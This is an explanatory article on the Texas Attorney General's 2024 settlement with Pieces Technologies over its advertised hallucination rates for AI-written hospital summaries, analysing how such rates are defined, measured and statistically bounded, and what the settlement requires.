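Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time, and the state's investigation found the company's figures "likely inaccurate", according to the Office of the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It paid no penalty, although the state's consumer protection law allows up to $10,000 per violation,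 according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

The announcement contains no estimate of the true rate and no example of an error that Pieces had missed. One sentence states that Pieces made deceptive claims, while another says only that the figures "may have deceived" hospitals. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, asked the Attorney General's office how it had investigated and got no reply. A Pieces spokesperson told the site that the inquiry had included an interview and extensive documents on the company's metrics and calculations. The state may have found real errors in the summaries, or it may only have found too little evidence for the advertised rate, in which case the rate could still be accurate.

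Pieces accused the Attorney General of misrepresenting the agreement. In a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and concerns only how Pieces reports hallucination rates. The settlement did not resolve whether the rate was false, because Pieces admitted nothing and no court ruled on the question.

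### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000

Pieces had published a much higher rate a year earlier, when its software passed one million summaries. Its August 2023 press release (Pieces Technologies, 2023) gives the hallucination rate as "<.001" in its opening points and the severe hallucination rate as "less than 0.1%" in the text. If .001 is a fraction, both figures mean less than 1 in 1,000. Later that year, when the software had written more than two million summaries, the company put the severe rate at "under 0.001%", according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems*. That means less than 1 in 100,000, a limit one hundred times lower.

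The software may have improved that much. Ruben Amarasingham, the chief executive, said in the August release that the error rate was improving rapidly and that Pieces was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries. But a percent sign added by mistake to ".001" would have produced the same change. The figures were published without the number of summaries checked or errors found, so readers can't tell from them which happened.

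By September 2024, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At that volume, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 5,400 summaries with a severe error, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54.

The agreement cites two advertised claims, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. If "critical" and "severe" are separate classes of error, the limits may match because Pieces had found no errors of either kind, so that both depended only on how many summaries it had checked.

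### What "severe" leaves out

The Pieces spokesperson described the company's method to Healthcare Dive. It has three steps:

1. The system picks clinical summaries at random.
2. An "adversarial AI", a program that looks for faults in the summaries, compares each one with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination.
3. A physician reviews the flagged summaries, decides whether the errors are severe, corrects them and comments on the changes.

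The rate therefore leaves out every hallucination that Pieces doesn't consider severe. It is unclear where the company draws that line, since neither its 2023 release nor the statement reported by Legal Newsline defines "severe". Pieces points out that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a standard, but without one, a hospital needs Pieces's own definition to interpret the rate.

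Abridge, which also sells AI documentation for clinicians, publishes definitions. It calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably worsen care or has a real chance of causing substantial harm. Abridge treats subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, as especially serious because readers are less likely to notice them. Under that rule, two equally wrong doses can be classified differently if one is absurdly large and the other looks normal.

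Doshi (2026) makes a good argument in *Beyond Accuracy* for separating errors by severity. He objects that most measures of medical hallucination treat all errors as equally severe, which hides the dangerous ones. He proposes scoring answers for language that could cause harm if someone acted on it, such as treatment instructions, contraindications, signs of urgency and high-risk drugs. The method doesn't judge whether the advice is correct. It would be easier to repeat than one physician's opinion, but it might give a low score to a false "No known allergies", which contains no instruction but could kill a patient allergic to penicillin.

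A hospital needs to know both the rate of severe hallucinations and the total rate. A summary that gives the wrong day of admission probably won't hurt anyone, but knowing how often such small fabrications occur would help staff judge how far to trust the rest. A hallucination rate also doesn't count missing facts, which Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes as the main concern about AI-drafted hospital summaries.

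### Before or after correction

Each step of a review like the one Pieces described can lower the published number. The figures below are invented and follow 100,000 summaries through such a review:

| Summaries counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contain any fabricated statement | 2,000 | 2% |
| Contain a severe one | 40 | 0.04% |
| Contain a severe one that the software flags | 24 | 0.024% |
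| Contain one that the physician also calls severe | 16 | 0.016% |
| Still contain one of those 16 after correction | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, one summary in fifty contains something made up. A company could advertise the rate in the last row as "less than 1 per 100,000", even though 24 summaries with severe errors remain in the sample.

It is unclear from Pieces's public accounts whether the company counted errors before or after the physician corrected them. In the 2023 release, Pieces credits the low rate to a combination of methods that includes "human-in-the-loop supervision", which suggests that people had corrected at least some errors before the company counted them. The spokesperson's description is consistent with either possibility.

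Correcting a random sample makes it unlike the summaries that nobody reviewed. Suppose the 100,000 summaries in the table were drawn from one million. The other 900,000 went to hospital staff without this review and, at the same rate, would contain 360 severe errors. A rate measured after correction would describe only the 100,000 summaries that a physician might have fixed. Even among those, a nurse could have read an error before it was corrected, because the software writes its summaries in real time.

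A company that corrects every note automatically has a better reason to report its hallucination rate after correction, because that rate is closer to what doctors see. The rate before correction measures how well the model writes. Tortus, another seller of AI clinical notes, describes in *Hardening The Shell* how it ran its hallucination detector on more than 500,000 consultations and then built a system to remove what the detector found. If both rates come from the same detector, neither includes the errors it misses.

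In the 2023 release, Nicholas Desai, chief medical officer at Houston Methodist Sugar Land, a hospital that used the software, cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians had made to its summaries. The low edit rate shows that clinicians found the summaries usable, but it is weak evidence about severe errors, since a busy doctor may not correct a dose that is plausible but wrong.

### How many summaries the claim requires

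A rate of 1 in 100,000 is very hard to demonstrate, even for a company whose software achieves it. Suppose reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, reviewers must check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If they find one, they must check about 474,000 in total, and if they find two, about 630,000.

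Ordinary hospital studies are far too small for this. Epocrates summarises one from May 2026 in which physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries and judged none likely to cause severe harm or death. By the formula, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 3,000 per 100,000.

It would be impractical for clinicians to read 300,000 summaries closely. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full time for a year. Looking only for severe errors would be quicker, but even at five minutes per summary it would take 25,000 hours.

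It therefore makes sense for Pieces to screen the summaries with software. If the software flags 1% of 300,000, physicians have only 3,000 to read. But the claim then depends on the software's recall. When the review catches a share r of severe errors, the bound becomes 3/(r × n), so the sample has to be larger. Pieces would need 375,000 summaries without a confirmed error at 80% recall, and more than 2.1 million at 14%, the estimate for Lynx in the Zanzibar audit.

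Measuring that recall is difficult because severe errors are rare. Physicians could read some of the summaries that the software passed, but finding no severe errors in 1,000 of them would only show that fewer than 3 in 1,000 contain one. Planting errors in summaries and counting how many the software catches takes less work. If it catches all of 50 planted errors, its recall on errors of that kind is at least 94%, with 95% confidence, though the model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

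Errors can also carry over from one summary to the next, so a patient's summaries are not independent tests. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each. If the software invents an allergy on a patient's first day, it may repeat it in every later summary. If reviewers check all the summaries for each patient they select, and every error persists throughout the stay, their 300,000 summaries amount to about 21,600 independent cases, and the upper bound rises to 14 per 100,000. Reviewers can mostly avoid this problem by checking a few summaries from each of many patients.

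The result also applies only to the kind of document that reviewers checked, and the rate could be wrong for other kinds. Pieces has produced more than 10 million documents, including progress notes, discharge summaries and care plans, according to SmarterDx, whose software works alongside Pieces's.

Disproving the claim takes much less work. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a check of 10,000 summaries would find two or more severe errors less than 0.5% of the time. A fairly small sample could therefore have given Texas good grounds to doubt the figure, though the state hasn't said that it reviewed any summaries.

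### What Pieces agreed to do

The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise a company makes to the state without admitting fault. According to Healthcare Dive, if Pieces advertises an accuracy metric, it must disclose the metric's definition and the method used to calculate it. Privacy World instead reports that the advertised figures must agree with an independent auditor's findings. Healthcare Dive doesn't mention an auditor, so hiring one is probably an alternative to disclosing the method.

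Pieces must also tell current and future customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. According to Privacy World, the required details include the type of data and models behind a product and the product's risks to patients. Pieces has 30 days to answer written questions from the state about its compliance.

These duties cover much of what the advertisement left out. A hospital that knew the definition of "severe" and the method of calculation could see which row of the table above a rate resembles. However, the terms as reported set no minimum sample size and don't require Pieces to publish a rate. A company could avoid the disclosures by no longer advertising the number, which would leave hospitals with less information than before.

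Two days after the announcement, Rangel (2024) wrote in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the parties had filed the agreement in late August and expected court approval within weeks. The duties last five years, so she expected them to run through 2029, although Pieces can ask to end them after one year.

Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, breaking such an assurance is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to establish one unless the company rebuts it. The state can also reopen the matter at any time, and the agreement doesn't stop others from suing under the same law.

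### Later action by regulators

Rangel describes the Pieces agreement as the first settlement to address AI after an investigation into advertised accuracy figures. A few days later, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising nationally, announced several enforcement actions over AI, as Privacy World noted.

Texas has kept using its consumer protection law against technology companies, in disputes that have little to do with hallucination rates. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes a petition that the state filed in December 2025 against Epic Systems, which makes medical records software. The state mainly alleges anticompetitive conduct, but also claims that Epic used deceptive practices in dealing with hospitals and other healthcare providers. Unlike the Pieces agreement, the petition contains only the state's allegations.

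One similarity between the Epic petition and the Pieces case is that the allegedly deceived customers include hospitals, not only individual consumers. Law360 warns companies that the state could also treat blog posts, interviews and other public statements as potential violations. A company may therefore need the same evidence for a hallucination rate its chief executive mentions in an interview as for one in an advertisement.
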